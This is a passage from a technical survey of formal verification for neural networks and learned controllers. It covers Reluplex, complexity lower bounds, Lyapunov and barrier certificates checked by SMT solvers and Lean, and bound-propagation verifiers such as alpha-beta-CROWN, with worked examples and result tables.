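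*Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks* stores the result in a typed affine decision structure (TADS), which resembles a decision tree. A TADS replaces the network with a series of linear tests on the input, and each route through the tests ends in a linear formula for the output. For the running example, the tests would be x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ > 0, and the four formulas would be those in the table above. The TADS computes the same function as the network, so it can be used to explain the network's decisions without approximation, but it can also become exponentially large. The paper therefore extends TADS to partial symbolic execution. A partial structure can be exact for the paths it includes, but it provides no information about the others.

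Gopinath and colleagues follow only one path at a time. Their tool, DeepCheck, runs a network on an image of a handwritten digit, lets one or two pixels vary, and keeps the activation pattern fixed. The solver looks for pixel values that change the label. In one example, blackening a single pixel changed the label from "3" to "8". The tool had ranked this pixel 21st by its influence on the output, whereas a pixel-by-pixel search from the top left corner would have reached it on the 346th attempt.

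If the solver finds no such values, changing those pixels cannot change the label as long as the activation pattern stays the same. A change that switches even one neuron leads to a different path, which the query does not cover. The paper sometimes describes this result as a proof of robustness without repeating that condition.

### Reluplex splits only when it has to

Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle networks with about 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, raised this to 300 by postponing for as long as possible the choice of whether each neuron is active or inactive. It extends the simplex method, which lets variables temporarily violate their bounds, by also letting a neuron's output temporarily differ from the ReLU of its input.

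The paper demonstrates this on a network with one input x and two hidden neurons:

a₁ = x, a₂ = −x, h₁ = ReLU(a₁), h₂ = ReLU(a₂), y = h₁ + h₂

The query asks whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1.

1. Every variable starts at 0. This violates y ≥ 0.5, so Reluplex sets y to 0.5 and adjusts h₁ to 0.5 to preserve the last equation.
2. Now h₁ is 0.5, but ReLU(a₁) is still 0. Reluplex repairs the neuron by setting a₁ to 0.5.
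3. The first equation then requires x = 0.5, and the second requires a₂ = −0.5.
4. Since ReLU(−0.5) is 0, the second neuron is already correct. The answer is sat, with x = 0.5.

Reluplex did not have to split either neuron. (The paper says that this network always outputs its input, but the equations give |x|, which equals x only when x is not negative.)

Repairs can also loop, with one undoing another. The implementation counts the repairs to each neuron and splits the neuron into its two cases when the count reaches five. Once every neuron has a fixed state, only a linear program remains, so the search must end.

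Reluplex can also determine whether a neuron is active by deriving bounds. In the running example, h₁ and h₂ are each at most 2. If y is at least 2.5, then h₁ and h₂ must each be at least 0.5. Both neurons are therefore active, and only the first of the four patterns is left to check. Katz and colleagues observed that after they split about 10% of the neurons in the ACAS Xu networks, bounds often determined the state of all the others.

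They first compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight simple queries about these collision avoidance networks, with a limit of four hours each. Z3 and CVC4 solved none, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and the linear programming software Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, none in more than 93 seconds. All eight queries were satisfiable, so they did not test how well the solvers could prove safety. The main experiments included many unsat results:

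| Property | Answer | Total time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores below 1,500 for a distant, slow intruder | unsat on 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 394,517 s | 1,522,384 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory in similar conditions | sat on 35 networks | 82,419 s | 284,515 |
| (same property) | unsat on 1 network | 463 s | 88,388 |
| No "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, first version | unsat on 42 networks | 28,156 s | 52,080 |
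| (second version) | unsat on 42 networks | 12,475 s | 23,940 |
| No strong turn at a large vertical separation | timeout on 1 network | – | – |
| After "weak left", at a large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | sat on 1 network | 40,102 s | 116,697 |

The unsat results for the first property took an average of about 37,000 splits and 2.7 hours per network. The 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰ possible patterns. If they are spread evenly over the six hidden layers, the region formula allows up to about 10³⁸ regions for the five inputs. Reluplex can eliminate large groups of patterns without checking each one, so neither number predicts its running time.

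The 35 counterexamples in the second row were acceptable, because the networks are designed to favour their previous advisory. The counterexample in the last row confirmed a mismatch between the network and the lookup table it was meant to replace, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The size of the input region also affected the time. For one test point, proving that the advisory stayed the same within a distance of 0.01 took 6 seconds. At 0.05 it took 1,331 seconds, and at 0.1 it took 14,560, probably because fewer neurons keep the same state, active or inactive, throughout a larger region.

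The implementation used floating-point arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues checked for accumulated rounding errors but acknowledged that these checks do not guarantee soundness. Newer verifiers rely more on bounds computed layer by layer.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because running the network on a proposed counterexample is enough to check it. They proved it is NP-hard by turning 3-SAT, a Boolean problem, into a network. Each clause of a 3-SAT formula contains three variables, any of which may be negated. The network has one input for each variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true.

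- The expression 1 − x gives "not x".
- The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) gives the "or" of three values. It is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.
- The output adds up the results for all the clauses.

If the formula has n clauses, the output can equal n only if some assignment satisfies all of them. A fast verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

This argument assumes that every input is exactly 0 or 1, but a verification query can only restrict an input to a range such as [0, 1]. The paper deals with this by calculating

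ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for each input and a small number ε, and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this step fails, because the result lies in that range for every x between 0 and 1. Requiring it to equal ε repairs the proof: for ε below ½, only x = 0 and x = 1 meet that condition.

The reduction requires one network input for each variable in the formula, so it does not show that verification is hard for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five.

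### Networks with few inputs

In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) study how verification time grows with the number of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed. For networks with one hidden layer, they give a polynomial-time algorithm. The neurons' hyperplanes divide the input space into polynomially many regions, and the algorithm uses a known method to find them without testing all 2ⁿ activation patterns of the n neurons. In each region, it solves a linear program for each condition on the output.

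Their second result concerns two-level lattice networks, which take the minimum of each of several groups of linear functions and output the largest of these minima. The order of the linear functions' values at a point therefore determines which function the network outputs. This order can change only where two functions are equal, so N functions need at most N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes, and the same algorithm works.

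Both running times are exponential in the number of inputs, which is consistent with the proof of NP-hardness. Lattice networks can represent any function that a ReLU network computes, but the lattice version of a deep network can need exponentially more neurons. The polynomial bound applies to this larger size, so the conversion does not make deep networks easy to verify.

For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, enumerating regions takes about nᵈ steps, which raises the question of whether d has to appear in the exponent of n. A running time of 2ᵈ·n³ would still be exponential in d, but with 100 neurons and ten inputs it would mean about 10⁹ steps instead of 10²⁰. Problems that can be solved in this kind of running time, where the exponent of n doesn't depend on d, are called fixed-parameter tractable in d.

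Froese and colleagues show that verification almost certainly does not allow it, even with one hidden layer. They start from a graph whose nodes have k different colours and ask whether it contains one node of each colour such that every two of them are connected. The network has one input per colour:

1. Every node receives a number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum.
2. For each colour, a group of neurons outputs 1 when that colour's input equals the number of one of its nodes. The output falls to 0 a short distance away.
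3. For each pair of colours, another group outputs 1 when the two inputs add up to the sum for a connected pair of nodes. It also falls to 0 nearby.
4. The network adds up all these outputs.

With three colours, there are three groups of each kind. The network's maximum output is 6 if the graph contains a suitable triangle and at most 5 otherwise. Deciding whether the output can exceed 5 therefore solves the graph problem.

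The reduction uses k inputs, so a method that removed d from the exponent would also remove k from the exponent of the graph problem. That would contradict the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption that 3-SAT has no subexponential algorithm. Under this assumption, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d. Froese and colleagues leave open whether the constant factor could be smaller, for example whether some method could run in time n to the power d/2.

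Depth also increases the exponent. With L hidden layers, enumeration takes about n^(Ld) time, and under the same assumption, the paper rules out an exponent that grows only like L + d. If depth is unlimited, verification is NP-hard even with a single input variable. The proof encodes many choices as the digits of one large number, which successive layers extract one by one. Ferlez and Shoukry's polynomial bound for shallow networks therefore cannot extend to networks of arbitrary depth unless P = NP.

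These lower bounds rely on specially constructed networks. Requiring weights to be small and sparse does not remove the difficulty, because the construction with one hidden layer already uses small, sparse weights. Froese and colleagues say it is unclear which assumptions would keep the number of regions small, or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them.

### Enumerating cases and dividing space

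Path explosion and box splitting can both make verification take exponential time, but for different reasons. A ReLU network has finitely many activation patterns, and once a solver fixes one, a linear program gives an exact answer however large the region is. Boxes divide a continuous space and can always be split further. The number of boxes a proof needs depends on how close the system comes to violating the claim.

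To prove that y stays below 2.001 in the running example, a solver has to check at most four activation patterns. With forward interval evaluation alone, it would need 2,048 slices, since each slice must be narrower than 0.001. A margin ten times smaller would require eight or sixteen times as many slices, depending on whether bisection needs three or four more rounds, but still at most four patterns.

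For other networks, splitting the input domain into boxes works better. Networks with tanh neurons have no activation patterns to enumerate. A ReLU network with two inputs and thousands of neurons has an enormous number of conceivable patterns, but restricting the inputs to a small box may fix most of its neurons as active or inactive. Each kind of branching can also reduce the work left for the other, because a smaller box can fix more neurons, and a choice of pattern can rule out part of a box.

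### Running a controller for several steps

A network that controls a machine runs again and again, and each decision affects its next input. If xₜ is the state at step t and N is the network, a simple linear system evolves as

xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·N(xₜ),

where A and B are fixed matrices. To ask whether the system can become unsafe within k steps, the user writes the network into the formula k times, with separate variables for each step. This is called unrolling. A network with n ReLUs then contributes kn of them, with 2 to the power kn conceivable patterns.

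The region formula gives a lower limit on what the solver may face, but one that also multiplies at each step. With two state variables and one layer of 20 ReLUs, each step has at most 211 regions:

| Steps | Most sequences of regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 211 |
| 2 | 44,521 |
| 3 | about 9.4 million |
| 5 | about 418 billion |

The unrolled system behaves like a deeper network with the same inputs, because the starting state determines all later states. If an unknown disturbance can act at each step, each step also adds inputs, so both factors in the exponent grow. If the machine switches between several modes, each step also multiplies the number of cases by the number of modes.

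How many sequences actually occur depends on the system's behaviour. If the function t from above describes how a system with one state variable changes at each step, the number of linear pieces doubles every time, and reaches 1,024 after ten steps. A system that settles down behaves very differently. Suppose the controller moves the state towards 0 by at most 1 per step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − (ReLU(xₜ + 1) − ReLU(xₜ − 1) − 1).

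The two neurons have three reachable patterns, one for states above 1, one for states from −1 to 1, and one for states below −1. Ten steps allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of patterns. But if the state starts between −2.5 and 2.5, it reaches 0 within three steps and stays there, so only five sequences occur. A solver that checks feasibility after each step would discard the rest early.

Sometimes the user can avoid unrolling. Ferlez and Shoukry adapt their algorithm to check whether every state in a region leads to a state in the same region. If so, and the region contains no unsafe states, a system that starts there stays safe for any number of steps. The solver has to consider only one copy of the network, but the user first has to find a suitable region.

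## What these solvers have proved about learned models

The first proofs of this kind concerned very small networks. Pulina and Tacchella's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) studies a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of the arm's six joints. The network has one hidden layer, with only three sigmoid neurons according to a review on the blog decomposition.al, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016). In all 141 training examples, the tip was within 0.35 metres of the centre. Pulina and Tacchella asked whether the network could ever predict a position further out.

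A tool called NEVER replaces the sigmoid with steps. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so its value rises by at most p/4 across a step of width p. The solver HySAT then looks for a violation in the simplified network. If the violation does not occur in the real network, NEVER makes the steps narrower and repeats the search.

| Allowed distance from the centre | Result | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
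| 0.35 m | Unsafe | 8 | 1.95 s |
| 0.55 m | Unsafe | 12 | 6.87 s |
| 0.575 m | Safe | 11 | 6.16 s |
| 0.6 m | Safe | 1 | 0.79 s |

The most extreme prediction is therefore between 0.55 and 0.575 metres from the centre, well outside the range of the training data. Limits close to this value took the most rounds. As decomposition.al points out, a programmer could clip the output to the allowed range, and geometry gives the position without learning.

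In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues studied a neural network that controls a cart on a rail to balance a pole. Every 20 milliseconds, the sigmoid network, which has two hidden layers, takes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, then sets the force on the cart. They used the solver iSAT3, a successor of HySAT that prunes and splits intervals as dReal does.

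Unrolling the control loop added hundreds of constraints for each step, and iSAT3 completed only three steps, or 60 milliseconds of motion, within the 15-minute limit. Building the network and the physics into the solver as single operations left five variables per step and cut the time for three steps from 660 seconds to 0.4. With this change, 500 steps, or ten seconds of motion, took 75 seconds. The longest run needed 1,024-bit numbers because the intervals widened with every operation.

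The 500-step result is for a property that mostly requires calculating forward from a range of starting states. For a property that also required reasoning backwards from outputs to inputs, the longest test had ten steps. The physics was approximated numerically with no bound on the error, so the proofs apply only to the simulated pole. Scheibler and colleagues still considered the horizons short and the properties basic. Grundt, Jurj and colleagues later added a dedicated pruning rule for the sigmoid to iSAT (*Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, 2022).

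### Certificates as formulas to refute

A certificate can prove a claim about all future times without unrolling. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, define several kinds for systems of the form dx/dt = f(x), where f already includes the controller. For stability, they use a Lyapunov function, which behaves like a store of energy that runs down as the system settles. If x* is the equilibrium, so that f(x*) = 0, a Lyapunov function V on a domain X must satisfy:

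- V(x*) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in X;
- V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 at every other state in X.

V̇ is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory. The chain rule gives it directly from the current state, so nobody has to solve the differential equation. After checking that V(x*) = 0, the user asks the solver for a violation of the other two conditions:

x ∈ X ∧ x ≠ x* ∧ (V(x) ≤ 0 ∨ ∇V(x) · f(x) ≥ 0).

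An unsat answer proves that all trajectories starting close enough to x* converge to it, but doesn't show how close they must start. A trajectory that starts elsewhere in X could leave X while V is still falling. To cover a given set of starting states, the user needs a level β for which the region V ≤ β contains that set and lies inside X. No trajectory can leave this region, because V would have to rise.

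For safety, Edwards and colleagues use a barrier certificate, a function B that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones:

- B ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- B > 0 at every unsafe state;
- Ḃ < 0 wherever B = 0.

A trajectory could become unsafe only by crossing the boundary B = 0 while B was rising, which the last condition rules out. The solver searches for a violation of each condition separately.

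One of the certificates from Cao and colleagues shows how such a proof works. The system has two state variables, starts within 0.6 of the origin, and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). A language model proposed a controller and, after a change of sign to match the definition above, the barrier B = x₁² + x₂² − 1. At the starting states, B is at most −0.64. Every unsafe state is more than 1.8 from the origin, so B is positive there. On the boundary, which is the unit circle,

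−Ḃ = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (x₁²/5 − 7/5)x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

The two fractions add up to at least 1, the product term is at least −0.7, and the cosine term is never negative. Ḃ is therefore at most −0.3.

Z3 proved the conditions on the starting and unsafe states, and cvc5 proved that the controller stays within its limits. The boundary condition is the one mentioned earlier that needed Lean, partly because dReal requires bounded variables. But both variables already lie in [−1, 1] on the unit circle, so stating those bounds would have given dReal an equivalent query it accepts.

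### Training a candidate against the solver

A solver can check a certificate, but something else has to propose one. Counterexample-guided synthesis alternates between the two tasks:

1. Choose a form for the certificate, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients or a small neural network.
2. Sample some states and adjust the parameters until the conditions hold at all of them.
3. Ask the solver for any state in the domain that violates a condition.
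4. If the answer is unsat, stop. The candidate is a valid certificate.
5. Otherwise, add the violating state to the samples and return to step 2.

The training in step 2 has no guarantee, but the proof does not need one because it depends only on the solver's final unsat answer.

Take a damped pendulum with angle x₁ and angular velocity x₂:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −sin x₁ − x₂.

Suppose that training first produces V = x₁² + x₂². Then V̇ = 2x₂(x₁ − sin x₁) − 2x₂², and the solver can return the state (0.9, 0.05), where V̇ is about 0.007. The pendulum's physical energy, 1 − cos x₁ + x₂²/2, also fails because its rate of change, −x₂², is 0 whenever the pendulum stops at the end of a swing. A quadratic V needs a term in x₁x₂ to keep decreasing at such states, and counterexamples there push the training towards one.

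In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao used this loop to train a controller together with a neural Lyapunov function, using dReal to search for violations. Fossil, a software library, also trains neural certificates this way. Edwards and colleagues extended it to train controllers alongside the certificates and to prove combined properties, such as that a system reaches a goal without entering an unsafe region and then stays in a chosen set.

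For systems and certificates that are not polynomial, Edwards and colleagues list dReal, iSAT3 and cvc5. Their example is a network of two tanh neurons,

g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3·tanh(1 − x) + 3/2.

A solver that supports tanh can prove that g is never negative for x ≥ 0, where its lowest value is about 0.18.

### Searching a whole box of coefficients

The loop rejects candidates one by one, so it must end if there are finitely many. With real coefficients it can run forever, because each new candidate can differ only slightly from the last. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, by Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, avoids this with the algorithm described earlier, which uses each counterexample to shrink a whole box of coefficients instead of picking a single candidate.

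For the pendulum, the candidates have the form V = c₁x₁x₂ + c₂x₁² + c₃x₂². At the state (0.9, 0), V̇ equals −0.705c₁, which rules out every candidate with c₁ ≤ 0. At (0, 0.9), V̇ equals 0.81(c₁ − 2c₃), which rules out every candidate with c₁ ≥ 2c₃. Once the state is fixed, each condition is an ordinary constraint on the coefficients, so the solver can prune with it as usual.

The solver can remove more of the box when it uses states that violate a condition by a wide margin. After finding a counterexample, it therefore runs a local optimiser to increase the violation. This made the solver faster on most of the paper's 24 global optimisation test problems, by a factor of about 250 on one of them, but slower on a few.

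With δ = 0.05, the solver took 44 seconds to find

V = 40.6843x₁x₂ + 35.6870x₁² + 84.3906x₂²

for the pendulum. The query covered states at a distance between 0.1 and 1 from the equilibrium. The region V ≤ 28.3 fits inside the unit disc and contains every state within 0.55 of the equilibrium, so all trajectories from there stay within the disc.

The other control example has a restoring force that varies over time: dx₂/dt = −x₂ − (2 + sin t)x₁, with dx₁/dt = x₂ as before. The solver found a function in 27 seconds,

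V = 54.6950x₁x₂ + 90.2849x₁² + 50.5376x₂²,

but the query restricted t to values between 0.1 and 1. At t = π/2, when the force is strongest, V rises at the state (0.3, −0.57). The function meets the conditions in the query, but it does not prove that the system is stable in the long run.

### The gap around the equilibrium

Both queries excluded a disc of radius 0.1 around the equilibrium. V and V̇ are exactly 0 at the equilibrium, so reducing δ cannot remove the false alarms that arise there.

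The simplest case is dx/dt = −x with V = x², which gives V̇ = −2x². A violation would be a nonzero x with −2x² ≥ 0, and there is none. The weakened condition is −2x² ≥ −δ, which holds whenever |x| ≤ √(δ/2). For δ = 0.001, this means |x| ≤ 0.022, approximately, and a smaller positive δ narrows the interval without eliminating it.

If the user excludes all states closer to 0 than r, the false alarm disappears when δ is below 2r². With r = 0.1, any δ below 0.02 is small enough. Shrinking the excluded region to r = 0.01 requires a δ below 0.0002, a hundred times smaller.

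The solver then proves nothing about the motion inside the excluded region. Every pendulum trajectory that starts in the region V ≤ 28.3 must reach the excluded disc, because V falls at no less than some fixed rate until then. V is at most 0.92 on the disc and falls again whenever the state leaves it, so the state then stays in the region V ≤ 0.92, which extends up to 0.18 from the equilibrium. This may be enough for an engineer who only needs the pendulum to stay nearly upright or nearly at rest, but the proof does not rule out a small oscillation that never dies out.

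A separate argument can sometimes close the gap. For x₁ between −1 and 1, sin x₁ equals s·x₁ for some s between 0.84 and 1. For the pendulum's V, this gives

V̇ = −(128.1x₂² + (168.8s − 30.7)x₁x₂ + 40.7s·x₁²).

The expression in brackets is positive at every nonzero state if (168.8s − 30.7)² is less than 4 · 128.1 · 40.7s. At s = 0.84, the two sides are about 12,300 and 17,500, and at s = 1 they are about 19,100 and 20,900. The left side minus the right is convex in s, so the inequality also holds for every s between these values. V therefore decreases all the way to the equilibrium, and the pendulum comes to rest.

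### How certificates scale with dimension

These examples have only two state variables. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) tested several methods on systems of increasing size, with a limit of ten minutes per task. Three trained a neural certificate and checked it with an SMT solver. Another used sum-of-squares programming, which writes a polynomial as a sum of squares to prove that it is never negative.

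| Method | Largest dimension accepted |
|---|---|
| Physics-informed network with SMT | 2 |
| Input-convex network with SMT | 2 |
| Neural Lyapunov function with SMT | 10 |
| Sum of squares | 20 |
| SCORE | 500 |

Zanotta and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, including those competing with their own, and used only test systems of the form dx/dt = Mx, where M is a dense matrix constructed to be stable. Standard linear algebra gives a quadratic Lyapunov function for such a system by solving one matrix equation, even with 500 variables. The system itself is therefore easy, and the low figures for SMT reflect the difficulty of checking neural certificates. Zanotta and colleagues attribute the timeouts to the networks' dense weights and nonlinear activations, and the third network's better result to its shallow structure.

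SCORE also offers a weaker, statistical guarantee. It samples many states, moves each one towards higher values of V̇ with random noise, and groups the results into blocks. It then fits a distribution to the highest value in each block and uses it to estimate an upper limit on V̇. SCORE accepts the certificate if the upper confidence bound on that limit is negative and the fit passes a test. The run with 500 variables used a nominal confidence level of 99.99%.

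This figure holds only if the random search has run long enough to reach its long-term distribution, which Zanotta and colleagues say no finite set of samples can generally confirm. V̇ must also have isolated peaks and no flat top, the blocks must be large, and a separate local analysis must already have proved the conditions near the equilibrium. Zanotta and colleagues therefore call the result a conditional statistical certificate. If the search misses a narrow region where V̇ is positive, SCORE can accept a false certificate.

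The estimate also becomes more sensitive to errors in the fitted shape parameter as the number of variables grows. The estimated limit is μ − σ/ξ, where μ, σ and ξ are the location, scale and shape of the fitted distribution. For an ordinary quadratic peak in N variables, the theory predicts ξ = −2/N. With 500 variables, ξ should be −0.004, which puts the limit 250σ above μ. If the fit gave −0.005 instead, the limit would drop by 50σ. With two variables, ξ should be −1, and the same error of 0.001 would move the limit by only about 0.001σ.

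On a two-dimensional oscillator, sum of squares certified 95% of the true region from which trajectories converge. SCORE certified 83% with the same polynomial but only 37% with its own certificate, so most of the gap came from the choice of certificate rather than from the check.

### Proving the exact conditions

LLM2Cert, a system by Cao and colleagues, combines SMT solvers with Lean instead of weakening the guarantee. A quick test on sampled states first removes the language model's bad candidates. LLM2Cert then sends each condition to Z3, cvc5, Yices and dReal, or to an agent that writes Lean proofs. If the solvers time out or return delta-sat, the condition goes to the Lean agent. LLM2Cert accepts a certificate only if every condition has an unsat answer or a complete Lean proof.

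LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 systems, including 66 of the 80 from earlier papers and 15 of the 25 that Cao and colleagues extended or created. It verified 57 without Lean and 60 without SMT solvers. SMT solvers proved 253 of the 296 conditions in the 81 certificates, and Lean proved the other 43. The SMT solvers had returned delta-sat for eight of those 43 and timed out on 13. LLM2Cert sent the other 22 directly to Lean, including three with no SMT encoding, which state that V grows without limit far from the origin.

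Cao and colleagues then fixed the 81 certificates and gave each approach up to 15 minutes per condition:

| Approach | Verified, 41 polynomial systems | Verified, 40 other systems | Average time per verified system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT only | 41 | 18 | 1.65 s and 8.30 s |
| Lean only | 30 | 34 | 512 s and 638 s |
| Both | 41 | 40 | 2.49 s and 239 s |

The last row had to be perfect because the test used only certificates that the combined system had already verified. The other rows show that SMT solvers are fast and reliable on these polynomial systems but fail on more than half of the others. Raising the time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes per condition increased the number of certificates they verified only from 58 to 59.

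The comparison with earlier tools shows how much relaxations such as the gap around the equilibrium matter. Fossil 2.0 verified 8 of the 49 systems it supports under its own conditions, and 5 of those 8 certificates passed a check of the exact conditions. LLM2Cert verified 38 of the 49. Across five earlier tools, 11 of 19 verified systems passed the exact check. Of the eight that did not pass, four gave inconclusive delta-sat results. Cao and colleagues also designed the benchmark, and they restated in exact form conditions that earlier papers had verified only approximately, so the test favours a system built for exact proofs. LLM2Cert did not solve two systems that earlier tools had verified.

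Most of these results also provide little evidence about large networks. In LLM2Cert, the certificates are formulas, the dynamics are explicit equations, and only 25 of the 105 systems have five or more state variables.

### Checking a vision network through an image generator

A network that reads camera images is harder to specify, because no formula describes which images show a road. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, used a second network for this. They wanted to check a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. The second network, the decoder, turns a distance d and a yaw angle θ (the direction of the car relative to the marker) into an image. With the two networks connected, the claim is

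|P(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres,

where G is the decoder and P is the network under test. dReal searches over d and θ for a violation, so it has to split two variables, although the image between the two networks has 256 pixels.

Both networks are small. The decoder has two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a final layer that produces a 16 × 16 image. The network under test averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels and passes the result to one layer of 64 tanh neurons. Serrano and colleagues trained both on 10,000 black-and-white images from a driving simulator.

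They divided the ranges of d and θ into 400 cells, each covering about 13 centimetres of d and 0.01 radians (0.6 degrees) of θ. The full run took 208 hours and processed up to five cells at once. Another experiment added a third variable, which controlled a gap in the lane marker, and allowed an error of 0.5 metres. Its network had a small convolutional layer followed by 32 tanh neurons.

| Experiment | Cells | Proved correct | Counterexample | Undecided |
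|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and yaw | 400 | 218 | 56 | 126 |
| Distance, yaw and gap | 242 | 89 | 88 | 65 |

Counterexamples took less time than proofs. Each counterexample gives a specific position of the car, so an engineer can see where the network fails without interpreting an image. In the first experiment, the failures occurred close to the marker at negative yaw angles and about three metres away at positive ones.

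The proofs apply to every image the decoder can generate from a cell, including views that no training example showed, but not to every image a camera could take from the same positions, because the decoder only approximates the simulator. Its images had a structural similarity of 0.823 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. Checking a more realistic vision system would require a larger decoder and a larger network under test, and Serrano and colleagues name the poor scaling of verification tools as the main drawback of their approach.

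## Methods that reduce the search

Before searching, most current verifiers for neural networks compute guaranteed bounds on the network's output, which takes polynomial time. If the bounds prove the claim, the verifier stops. Otherwise it divides the problem and computes tighter bounds for each part.

### Enclosing each neuron between two lines

Interval arithmetic keeps only a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value, so it loses how the neuron depends on the inputs. Linear bound propagation keeps part of this information by enclosing the activation function between two straight lines.

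Suppose the sum a that enters a ReLU neuron lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always active and h = a. If u is at most 0, it is always inactive and h = 0. When l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, meaning that its state depends on the input. The upper line then joins the two ends of the graph,

h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l),

and the lower line can be h ≥ s·a for any slope s from 0 to 1.

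Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give an example with a single unstable neuron. For x and y between 0 and 1, the network outputs the larger of the two:

max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x).

The sum y − x lies in [−1, 1], so intervals put the ReLU in [0, 1] and the output in [0, 2]. The overestimate comes from the dependency problem, since x occurs twice. The upper line for the neuron is (y − x + 1)/2, which still contains x. Adding the first term gives

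x + (y − x + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which is at most 1.5. The true maximum is 1. The line cancels half of the first x, and intervals cancel none of it.

In a deeper network, the verifier starts with the output and replaces each neuron with one of its lines, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line of every neuron with a positive coefficient and the lower line of every neuron with a negative one. The result is a linear function of the inputs, which is easy to maximize over a box by setting each input to one end of its range. The verifier finds the limits l and u for each neuron by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers first.

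In the running example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both sums lie in [−2, 2], so each upper line is (a + 2)/2. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ x₁ + 2. The variable x₂ has disappeared, and the bound is 3 instead of the 4 that intervals give. This still does not prove that y stays below 2.5, so the verifier has to split. It can cut the range of x₁:

| Range of x₁ | Range of each sum | Upper bound on y | Its largest value |
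|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | x₁ + 2 | 3 |
| [−1, 0] | [−2, 1] | (2x₁ + 4)/3 | 1.33 |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | 4(x₁ + 1)/3 | 2.67 |
| [0, 0.5] | [−1, 1.5] | 1.2(x₁ + 1) | 1.8 |
| [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 2] | 0.8(2x₁ + 1) | 2.4 |

The second, fourth and fifth rows cover the whole square and prove the claim with three boxes. Forward interval evaluation needed eight slices.

The verifier can also split on whether each neuron is active. If the first neuron is inactive, y is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, which never exceeds 2. If it is active, the bound is still 3, so the verifier must also split on the second neuron. y is then at most 2 in both resulting cases, and the verifier has checked three cases instead of four. When both neurons are active, their linear expressions add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2, whereas interval bounds would still give 4 even though neither neuron is unstable.

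A verifier that only propagates linear bounds can return an inconclusive result for a safe network, so it is sound but not complete. Branching makes it complete for ReLU networks but brings back the exponential worst case.

### Branching on neurons

Alpha-beta-CROWN won the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The alpha and beta in the verifier's name refer to two sets of numbers that it adjusts to tighten the bounds.

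The alpha values are the slopes of the lower lines. For example, ReLU(x) − x/2 equals |x|/2, so its minimum for x between −1 and 1 is 0. A lower line of slope 0 or 1 gives a bound of −0.5, while a slope of ½ gives exactly 0. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can search for good slopes by gradient ascent without risking a false proof.

The beta values use the splits to tighten the bounds. Suppose propagation has produced the upper bound 2x₁ + x₂ on the square, in a branch where a neuron with the sum x₁ + x₂ is inactive. On the whole square, 2x₁ + x₂ can reach 3. But x₁ + x₂ is never positive in this branch, so subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) for any positive β never lowers the expression, and the result is still a valid upper bound. With β = 1, the bound becomes x₁, which is at most 1. This is the true maximum of 2x₁ + x₂ in the branch, and the program finds it without calling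 a linear programming solver.

A graphics processor (GPU) can do these calculations for many branches at once. For activation functions such as tanh, alpha-beta-CROWN splits a neuron's range into smaller pieces, where the linear bounds fit more closely. It also adds cutting planes, which are linear constraints that every real run of the network satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. For smaller networks, it can pass the bounds to a mixed integer programming solver.

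Duong and colleagues use similar bounds, together with linear programming, as the theory solver in NeuralSAT's DPLL(T) loop. If the bounds rule out a violation, NeuralSAT records the conflict as a clause. On the running example, a run could look like this:

1. NeuralSAT assumes that the first neuron is inactive. The bound on y is 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5, so it learns that the first neuron must be active.
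2. It assumes that the second neuron is active too. Now y = 2x₁, which is at most 2, so it learns that the second neuron must be inactive.
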